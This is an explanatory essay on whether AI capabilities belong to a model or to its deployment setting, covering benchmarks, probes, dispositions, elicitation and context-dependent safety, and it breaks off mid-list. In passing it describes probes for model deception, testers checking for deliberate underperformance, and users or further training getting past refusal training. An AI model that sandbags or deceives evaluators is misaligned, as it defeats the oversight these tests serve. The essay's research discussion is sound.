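# Whether AI Capabilities Can Be Studied Apart from Their Deployment Context

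## Models, settings and what a test leaves out

Companies, academic researchers and government institutes test AI models before the public uses them, mostly under simplified conditions. A typical test sends a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) a list of questions and scores the answers. Some researchers also read a model's internal activity while it processes texts they have prepared. People use these results to predict how the model will perform and behave in a product, where it will do tasks for users. Researchers disagree about how reliable those predictions are and, more fundamentally, about whether it makes sense to say that a model has a capability without saying where and how someone is using it.

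*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical products that run on the same model. The first passes a question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second adds software that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. If a user asks about a drug interaction, the first product answers the question as asked, while the second asks for the missing patient information and makes no recommendation until it has it. Real products often differ in this way.

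### The parts of a deployed system

The *model* here means only the trained weights, the numbers set during training. The *scaffold* is the software around the model. The *deployment context* covers the system's users, tasks, rules and oversight. The scaffold and deployment context together make up the *setting*, which is everything outside the weights that shapes behaviour.

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the relation as

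B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, as a user or an inspector would see it. M is the model's weights. S is the scaffold, which here includes the prompt, memory, tools, user interface and retrieval (software that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input). C is the deployment context, which covers who the users are, what field the tasks come from and who oversees the work. The two medical products have the same M and, we can suppose, the same C, but S differs, and so B differs. The f means only that behaviour depends on all three inputs. It doesn't specify how, so it leaves open, for instance, whether a scaffold that improves one model will improve the next. Most systems pick their words partly at random, so B is better understood as a range of likely behaviours than as a single one.

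M and S have to be distinguished carefully because the weights alone only turn a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into a score for each possible next token. Other software has to split the text into tokens, choose a token using the scores, and repeat the process, so nobody observes the output of M by itself. Even the barest test has a minimal scaffold, S₀, and a context, C₀, with no real user, and its result is f(M, S₀, C₀). The practical problem is what can be inferred from that one result about the results with other S and C.

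### Capability, trait and safety

A *capability* is what a model can do, such as adding long numbers or finding the fault in a program. A *trait* is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as caution or flattery; much of the technical literature says "propensity". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard curve from item response theory, the branch of psychological testing that models a test taker's chance of getting a given question right:

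P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. More ability never hurts. For a trait they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the trait, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that the task calls for, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve rises and then falls, because a model can fail by having too little of the trait or too much. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model chooses the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, so both miss the best option even if they can calculate the expected values. If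 u goes to infinity, a model can't have too much of the trait, so the falling part of the curve disappears and the formula becomes the one for capabilities again.

A system can therefore have the capability and fail because of the trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that can find the most productive way to assign staff to tasks but still assigns them badly because of a bias about age or gender. There is some evidence that capabilities and traits vary separately in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts tool-using models under pressure and records whether they use tools that safe conduct would rule out. It found general capability "largely decoupled" from the tendency to use such tools.

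The safety of a deployed system depends on S and C as well as on what the model can do and tends to do. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of hallucination, the invention of false statements. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy and, if it has the power to act, process the wrong refund.

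Claims about one of these subjects are easily mistaken for claims about another. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue only about alignment in deployment, where alignment means roughly whether a system does what the people who rely on it need and intend. They accept that a benchmark of truthful answers measures a real property of the model. Their paper does not support the claim that models have no capabilities of their own. In the other direction, proof that a model has mastered drug interactions would not show that either medical product is safe, though people are as often tempted to draw that kind of conclusion.

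### What a capability test does

Most capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

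To run such a test, the tester first chooses a fixed set of items to give every model. A template turns each item into a prompt, usually with an instruction about the form of the answer. The model receives each prompt in a fresh session and writes a reply. A scoring program extracts the final answer, compares it with the key, and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these marks.

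Tests fix these conditions because models given different questions in different wordings would be hard to compare. But this removes users who leave out relevant facts, and the model's chance to ask for them. A scoring rule that credits only the correct option would mark the second medical product wrong for asking about allergies. Fixed conditions usually also exclude stored records, past conversations and colleagues who might catch a mistake.

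A fixed format can also conceal a skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the false-belief test, which asks, for instance, where a person will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format one such test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. A score records what cognitive scientists call performance, the expression of an ability on a given occasion, rather than competence, the underlying ability.

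Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching as a metric, alone or with others, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it misses any improvements since. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders record which of eight aspects of interaction were scored by each of sixteen benchmarks, most of them benchmarks of alignment. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it. The eight aspects come from research on human-computer interaction, and they acknowledge that another tradition would have produced a different list, but a different list would not change the finding that none of these benchmarks scored help with checking.

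### What a probe does

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept or state from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the layers of the network compute for every token as text passes through. Someone who wants to detect deception, for example, starts by writing or collecting texts and labelling them, honest ones on one side and deceptive ones on the other. The researcher runs them through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits the classifier to them. A common choice is

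p = σ(w · h + w₀)

where h is the list of activations and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant w₀ until p comes out near 1 for the deceptive texts and near 0 for the honest ones. The researcher then freezes both, applies the formula to activations from new text, combines the scores of the single tokens by some rule, and treats a result above a threshold as a detection.

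A probe does not depend on the form of the model's answer, so it avoids one weakness of benchmarks, but it has its own simplifications. The model usually reads a text that someone else has prepared, whereas in use it would write its own during a task. No user replies, and the outcome has no consequences. The layer, the labels and the weights w stay fixed after fitting. The classifier also uses any difference between the two sets of text that helps to separate them, so if the deceptive examples happen to be longer or more dramatic, the probe may have learned to detect length or drama.

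### Construct validity and ecological validity

Psychologists developed the vocabulary for these problems long before language models existed. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test claims to measure. Bean and colleagues describe several ways a benchmark can lack it. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. A benchmark may also borrow its questions from an exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score gives little evidence of how a model handles problems with larger numbers.

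*Ecological validity* is how well results under test conditions predict what happens in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues' scheme treats it as one element of construct validity, but a test might measure mathematical reasoning very well and still be a poor guide to whether a model can tutor a child. Schmuckler's encyclopedia entry *Ecological Validity* (2026) uses the example of research on aggression in children. A study could be called ecologically valid because it took place in a school yard, because it looked at the exchanges that led up to an aggressive act, or because it recorded the act itself. These correspond to the three dimensions he proposed in 2001: the research setting, the stimuli, and the response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) restates them for language models as content, task and context.

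For a medical assistant, content is the input, which might be an exam question that supplies every relevant fact or a worried person's message that omits most of them. Task is what the model has to do, such as pick one of four options or decide whether it knows enough to answer. Context is the environment where the exchange takes place, and Wang and colleagues concentrate on this. Researchers generally reach a model through an API, which lets one program send text to another, while most people use a chat product with hidden instructions and filters. Context validity is their term for whether a measurement made in one environment holds in the other.

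The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" for a different concept, the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it indicates. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that psychologists now use the term to dismiss experiments without saying which "real world" they have in mind. Schmuckler himself warns against using it as a "checkbox" or a "cudgel". Holleman and colleagues propose naming the particular context to which a result is supposed to apply. For AI, that means a test has ecological validity only for a stated S and C.

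### Three views of what a capability is

On the first view, a capability belongs to the model, and settings only reveal or hide it. On the second, a capability exists only in a setting, so the claim "this model can diagnose pneumonia" is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold, the users and the conditions. On the third, a capability is a pattern across settings, so describing it means describing how performance changes from one setting to another.

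Published definitions do not always fit a single view. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are close to the first view when they call a capability a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is close to the third, with its "stable performance pattern across structured evaluation conditions". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) falls between the two. It counts a capability as present in a model if the average score over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so after small changes of wording. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the activations can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training.

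Part of the disagreement is about how to use a word, and no experiment will settle that part. The rest turns on how large the differences between settings are and whether they follow any order. The first view leads one to expect that they shrink as testing improves. The second expects them to remain, and to be hard to foresee from results obtained elsewhere. The third also expects them to remain, but with enough regularity to allow prediction. Several factual questions bear on this:

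- When testers put more effort into elicitation, that is, into getting a model to show the most it can do by prompting, tools or further training, do its scores in different settings approach a common ceiling?
- Do models keep their order when the setting changes, or are there interaction effects, where a change of scaffold helps one model and leaves another as it was?
- How well do scores from bare tests predict results in products and with users?
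- Do models behave differently when their input looks like a test?
- Do probes still work on texts unlike the ones used to fit them, and do circuits (subsets of a model's components that reproduce its behaviour on a chosen task) still account for that behaviour on other tasks?
- Does a trait that appears in one setting, for instance in answers to a personality questionnaire, appear in others?

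## The view that capabilities belong to the model

If capabilities belong to the model, then the model in the two medical products can answer the question about drugs in both, and the second product's software only stops it from answering straight away. People usually talk about AI as if this were so. They say that a model can write working code and don't name a scaffold, much as they say that a friend can swim and don't name a pool. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin work out in detail what such a claim could mean, drawing on an older debate about properties like fragility.

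### Fragile glasses and packing material

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that concerns what an object would do in certain conditions. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if something struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine explicitly endorsed this analysis.

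Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998 discussed a case that seems to refute the simple analysis. Someone wraps a fragile glass in thick packing material. A blow would no longer break the glass, so the simple analysis implies that it has stopped being fragile. Most people would say that it's still fragile, and that this is why it was wrapped. The packing doesn't change the glass, but it blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Johnston calls this masking.

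Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to content filters, programs that check a model's output and withhold anything harmful. They imagine a perfect filter that catches every instance of some harmful output, such as hate speech. The model and filter together can't produce hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin say the model keeps its generic ability to produce it and lacks only a "deployment-specific" ability.

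Surroundings can also make an object seem to have a disposition it lacks. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a nearby man who hates styrofoam will tear it apart if he hears that sound. The dish would break if struck, but only because of the man, whom philosophers call a mimicker. A scaffold could similarly produce a result that looks like the model's own work.

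The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Choi and Gundersen reject the usual verdict that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. The equivalent for a model would be to replace the claim that it can produce hate speech with the claim that it can do so when no filter is attached, which puts part of the setting into the description of the capability. The usual reply is to imagine an exact duplicate of the glass with no packing. The duplicate is fragile, so the wrapped glass must be fragile too if dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself. A developer can make such a duplicate of a model by running one copy of the weights behind a filter and another without it. The reply still assumes that no disposition depends on an object's surroundings, which some philosophers deny.

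### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance, which came up earlier with the false-belief test, is similar. Noam Chomsky introduced it in linguistics. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form, and one who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction, and he takes his method for applying it from research on infants and animals.

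Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that poor control of the hands might explain this, so they had infants watch puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. A similar change of method gave the opposite result with a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

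The case of Nim matters because people could otherwise use the distinction to blame any failure on the test, and nobody could show that a model lacks a capability. Firestone's method is to name an obstacle, remove it, and see whether the failure remains. For language models, the obstacles include the wording of the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's scores, and the way software splits text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that models did significantly better on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles after researchers changed only how the text was split.

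A benchmark's fixed conditions may obstruct one model more than another, so Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, including its own prompts. They criticise HELM, a well-known evaluation framework, for deliberately using the same prompting strategy with every model.

### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin first define the model by its parameters and architecture, that is, by the mathematical function these specify. They treat everything else, including the tokenizer, the rule for choosing tokens, the prompt, filters and tools, as background conditions. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. It suits the way evaluators work, since evaluators vary these conditions and still speak of testing one model.

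The function stays fixed in every capability claim, but how many of the background conditions can vary depends on the claim. For a generic capability, all of them can. For a claim about a commercial chat product, only the user's prompting can vary, because the company has fixed everything else.

A simple definition would be that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will occasionally answer a question correctly, but nobody would say it has the capability to answer that question.

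Reliable success can still be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Real tests have had the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It succeeded largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset used to test causal reasoning.

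To exclude such cases they add a condition. A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for the part about explanation, and don't mean that the model has intentions. In symbols, roughly,

M can do X ⇔ for some B, P(success | trying, B) ≥ t

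where B is a set of background conditions and t is the standard of reliability, which may differ from one capability to another.

They also propose a test of whether a model is trying to do X. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "what is 23 + 34" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that was told to output 57 fails because it also outputs 57 for the new numbers. A model that was told to pick a random number between 50 and 60, and happened to pick 57, fails because its answer is likely to change with the wording. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34 can pass, and so count as trying to add, even though both answers are wrong.

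An evaluator would run many queries under several sets of conditions, throw away the outputs that fail the test of trying, and score the rest. If the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the result when few outputs are left. Even when many are left, the test can't separate two skills that always lead to the same outputs. For tasks such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Harding and Sharadin expect some claims will need evidence from inside the model.

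The definition helps explain why different prompting techniques work. A prompt that opens with a few solved examples shows the model which task to attempt, which makes it more likely to try. Asking the model to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

A content filter is outside the weights, as packing is outside the glass. Most chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and here the comparison is weaker because the training changes the weights themselves. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Harding and Sharadin argue that this makes a model less likely to try to do harmful things but barely changes its chance of success when it does try. They point out that the method changes the weights little compared with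 earlier training, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that users get around it with the right prompts.

They also consider what would follow if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the definition says that it still has the ability. To fix this, they suggest requiring that the model has some action practically available to it by which it would do X, where availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are.

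*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, by Handfield and Bird, raises a difficulty for the idea of masking. It argues that people can't have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule and merely have it masked by their own contrary dispositions, because some of the interference is relatively permanent and intrinsic to them. A refusal that training has put into the weights is likewise intrinsic to the model. If the argument carries over to models, anyone who claims that the capability is still there has to show it directly or show that the refusal isn't permanent.

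Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, supply some evidence for both. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose capabilities they knew in advance. They built some with a tool that compiles a program directly into a network's weights. One such model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same number, q, so a model could get the new answers right by counting the old letter and adding q, without learning to count the new one.

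The fine-tuned models generally kept the old capability and learned a small change on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The change was often confined to a few weights or neurons, and when the researchers removed those, the model could do its original task again. A simple probe could still read the old answers from the model's activations. When the researchers instead retrained the model on some of its original data, the old behaviour came back after a few steps. Learning a new skill would take far longer, so the quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning left most of the old skill in place.

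These results are from 2023 and mainly from artificial tasks, with some support from small language models trained on simple children's stories. The fine-tuning used small learning rates, so we can learn little from it about training designed to erase a capability. Jain and colleagues count a capability as present if a simple probe of any layer gives the right result, even if the model's answers never show it. Someone who thinks a capability must appear somewhere in behaviour would put more weight on the quick recovery than on the probe.

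More recent work has brought out capabilities without further training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose *Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities from absent ones, took two versions of a small Qwen model, one from before and one from after the training that improved its mathematics. They recorded the difference between the two versions' activations on a few unlabelled prompts, then used a linear map to convert it into a direction in the activations of a larger model that had not had the extra training. Adding this direction at every layer while the larger model answered questions raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%. The version of the larger model that had received the training scored 67.8%.

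In a second experiment, adding a direction for step-by-step reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a harder set of problems from 8.0% to 20.1%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies what the model had already learned in the first stage of training, which is plausible because the added direction doesn't contain the answer to any particular question. But the direction comes from another model, so "latent" here covers anything that this kind of outside intervention can bring out.

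### Benchmark scores that rise together

If a model's capabilities carry over from one test to another, a model that does well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Scores were positively correlated for all 28 pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.82. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and explained it by a single factor he called general intelligence.

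Krakauer also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for people. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, this method makes the common factor look larger than it is because it treats all variation as shared, even errors specific to one benchmark. Using factor analysis, which does allow for such errors, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

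Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this regularity to combine 41 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the item response curve from the previous section. A statistical procedure assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, choosing the numbers that best fit the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that took none of the same tests, provided that results from other models link those tests.

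A common factor does not necessarily reflect a common ability. Krakauer notes that later models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations, and that developers train on overlapping data and aim at known benchmarks. The pattern may also be weakening. Among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning, the first component explained only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, though he had just four models.

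The evidence also covers different tasks more than different settings. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure consist of questions and short programming problems. Their scores would correlate just as strongly even if the models ranked differently once companies had built products around them. Epoch AI's method estimates numbers for models and benchmarks but not for scaffolds or users. The index therefore depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model across settings, which its fit to benchmark scores can't confirm.

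### Copied weights and elicitation

Developers also have a practical reason to ask what a model can do in general. A company controls the scaffold and users' access in its own product. But if it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, other people can run copies without the company's filters, connect new tools or train the model further. The company can't test all of these settings in advance, so it would like to know the most that the model can do in any of them.

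*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. One kind of assessment starts with a step that experts think would stop most attackers, for instance skilled laboratory work, and tests whether the model would remove that obstacle. If it wouldn't, the obstacle would remain "even if a model were widely shared". An ordinary test of the finished product can't establish this, because a model that refuses to answer scores much the same as one that doesn't know the answer.

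The testers first decide whom they are worried about, because a well-funded group can do more with a model than a beginner with a few known tricks. Then they give the model the better prompts, tools, and extra computing time for reasoning that such people could provide. Many developers keep versions of a model that rarely refuse, and may fine-tune these on the dangerous subject. The testers also look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and compare its results with those of human experts.

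Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Under their definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions. One such set is enough to prove the capability, but failure under a hundred sets doesn't rule it out, because another set might work. The best score found so far is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, while a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating results as valid for a limited time, because people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release.

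### A model with a calculator

The more help the testers give, the harder it is to say whose capability they are measuring. Suppose a model nearly always gets 48,273 × 9,164 wrong when it has to answer immediately. A developer connects a calculator. The model now writes a request containing the two numbers, the scaffold runs the calculation and inserts the result into the text, and the model gives the correct answer, 442,373,772. It does equally well with other large numbers.

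On a literal reading of Harding and Sharadin's definition, the weights can multiply large numbers even when a calculator does the multiplication. The calculator counts as a background condition, although it plays the same part as the man who hates styrofoam. The model passes the test of trying, since its answer changes when a digit changes but not when the wording does, and it succeeds reliably. By the same reasoning, weights connected to a weather service can tell the temperature in Oslo.

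Harding and Sharadin don't discuss this case, but they do say that a scaffold can become so complex that it amounts to a new model. They could therefore reply that the combination of model and calculator has the capability while the original model lacks it. A calculator is a very simple addition, though, and they don't say how complex a scaffold has to be.

A better reply uses another of their distinctions, between what a model can do and what a person can do by using it. Beginners, for example, may be able to write malicious software with a model that can't write it alone. In the same way, this model can multiply *with a calculator*. The weights hold the capability to use one, which involves recognising that the question calls for multiplication, copying both numbers correctly and reporting the result. Another model might fail at any of these steps. A tester could check how much of the arithmetic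 the model does by secretly replacing the calculator with one that adds 1 to every product. A model that reports the wrong product, 442,373,773, was relying on the calculator for the arithmetic, while one that detects the error can do at least some arithmetic itself.

The reply works less well when the model and the scaffold share the calculation. Suppose that the model has no calculator but may write out the partial products and add them up. The scaffold only feeds the model's own text back to it, and every digit comes from the weights, so defenders can count this as the model's own multiplication. Now suppose that the scaffold is a program that splits the problem into single-digit products, asks the model for each one and adds them up itself. Defenders can accurately credit the model with multiplying single digits and the program with the method, but only after looking at what the scaffold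 did.

A developer worried about misuse wants to know what people could do with the weights and the tools they can get. It matters little whether the weights or the tools produce the result, since anyone who copies the weights can add a free calculator. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass it with tools released later, even though the weights are the same. The argument from copied weights therefore gives developers a reason to measure something that depends partly on which tools exist, and so can't be a property of the weights alone.

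## The view that capabilities exist only in a setting

A claim about a model alone can leave out something important, such as the calculator the model uses to multiply. Several writers think most claims about models alone have this fault. Their conclusions differ, though, and an argument for a modest conclusion is easily mistaken for an argument for a sweeping one, so it helps to name each conclusion.

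- *The claim about evidence*: tests of a model don't justify conclusions about how a system built on it will behave in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues defend this for alignment.
- *The claim about safety*: some properties, above all safety, are undefined until someone names a setting. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, hold this for most kinds of misuse, and many safety engineers hold it for machines in general.
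- *The claim about capabilities*: no capability or trait exists outside a setting.

The claim about evidence could be true even if capabilities were entirely in the weights. A driving test on an empty road is poor evidence about driving in heavy traffic, even though the skill belongs to the driver. The claim about capabilities is much stronger, and no author discussed in this section defends it without qualification. Its support comes from philosophers and anthropologists who argued for narrower conclusions.

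### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening something harmful, looks just like an ordinary email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment or the linked web page. A model asked to write the email has access to neither, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

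They find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about synthetic biology that any biologist might ask. Someone spreading disinformation could request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so a model that never wrote anything false could still help such a person.

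It follows that nobody can say whether an output is safe without describing its use, because the same email is harmless in one use and harmful in another. It also follows that training won't teach a model to tell the uses apart, because a malicious user can hide the relevant facts. The second conclusion depends on how much information the model has. An agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, might write the email and also build the fake login page, which would give it evidence of the harmful use. An attacker could hide that evidence by splitting the work between separate sessions.

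*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on context. Safety systems that infer the context from the request are easy to fool, since the adversary writes the request. The paper therefore proposes using other sources of context, such as checks on the user's identity or institution.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and they treat the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text the same way. They think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other failures. They also say it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people rely too much on faulty legal or medical advice. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as an exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model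 can't know whether someone consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because that gives up far less than refusing all emails would.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The nude images support him, because developers train the refusal into the model even though the harm depends on consent. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, list three places where a developer can impose limits: the training data, the weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the finished system. Someone who copies the weights avoids the guardrails but still gets the effects of training,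 though further training can undo them.

But O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, so it is compatible with the claim that safety is undefined without a setting. A drug company can put a childproof cap on every bottle, but whether the pills are safe still depends on who takes them.

### How safety engineers treat context

Engineers outside AI have long assessed safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In the factory, the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomous functions before they start work. A safety case, which sets out engineers' reasons for thinking a system is acceptably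 safe, by definition covers a specific application in a defined environment.

Safety engineers sometimes analyse a component without knowing how a manufacturer will use it. An automotive standard, ISO 26262, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues describe one that one of them advised on, an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. They report that covering every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design.

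Some developers and researchers make a similar argument for AI, based on what McDermid and colleagues call inability: the model can't cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. A small model that can only count letters would presumably qualify. Because this argument isn't tied to a particular setting, the earlier claim about safety needs correcting. A statement that something is safe must either name a setting or cover all the realistic ones. The second option is rarely possible for a capable general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if testers ask whether anyone can misuse a model, the answer is always yes.

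They would rather testers find out what attackers can now do with AI, such as whether it can automate an attack from gathering information about the target to hiding the traces. That might require building a purpose-made attack system rather than testing only the bare model. But the advice makes sense only if models contribute something to such a system, and some contribute more than others.

### The non-identifiability argument

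Vishwarupe and colleagues support the claim about evidence with an idea from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data could, at least in principle, settle its value. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we can't identify either of them. The argument uses the two medical products that run on the same model, and with its intermediate steps written out it goes as follows:

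1. The behaviour of a deployed system depends on the model, the scaffold and the deployment context: B = f(M, S, C).
2. Two products can have the same M and C but different scaffolds, S₁ and S₂.
3. Their behaviour can then differ: f(M, S₁, C) ≠ f(M, S₂, C).
4. A test of the model alone gives the same result, T(M), for both products, because their weights are identical.
5. Any rule that predicts behaviour from T(M) alone must make the same prediction for both products, so it will be wrong about at least one.

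Evidence about M therefore can't determine B unless S and C stay constant or make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that neither condition usually holds for deployed systems.

The first premise is hard to dispute because it leaves f open. The third needs only one pair of products. The medical pair is imaginary, but such pairs are easy to make. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with four conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In each, the user takes lisinopril for blood pressure and asks whether it's safe to add a potassium supplement that a doctor mentioned. Without special instructions, the model advises against starting potassium until the doctor has confirmed it, because lisinopril makes the body hold on to potassium. When instructed to clarify first, it asks about the dose, other conditions and recent blood tests. When instructed to agree a plan, it lists five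 steps and waits for approval. When instructed to help the user check the answer, it adds its confidence, its assumptions and the circumstances in which the advice would be wrong.

These are single conversations picked as illustrations, so they show only that such differences can occur. They also suggest that something stays the same, since in all four the model treats potassium as a possible danger for someone on lisinopril. The instructions concern how to handle a question, so the model's knowledge of the drug interaction presumably comes from its weights.

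So the argument shows that M doesn't determine B, but it leaves open whether M has properties of its own. Whether a table fits in a room depends on both the table and the room, but the table still has a length. Two models in the same scaffold can also behave differently, so S alone doesn't determine B either, but that doesn't mean scaffolds have no properties. Vishwarupe and colleagues call model-level properties "genuine targets of evaluation".

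It also doesn't follow that M gives us no information about B. Knowing a table's length, for example, lets us rule out rooms that are too small for it. Testing a model might narrow down a product's likely behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, and only experiments can show which.

### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to say what kind of evidence they have, and they distinguish four levels.

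- *Model level*: what training has built into the model.
- *Response level*: the model's outputs for fixed inputs, such as whether its answers are true or follow instructions.
- *Interaction level*: how the model takes part in a longer exchange, such as whether it asks about an unclear request or repairs a misunderstanding.
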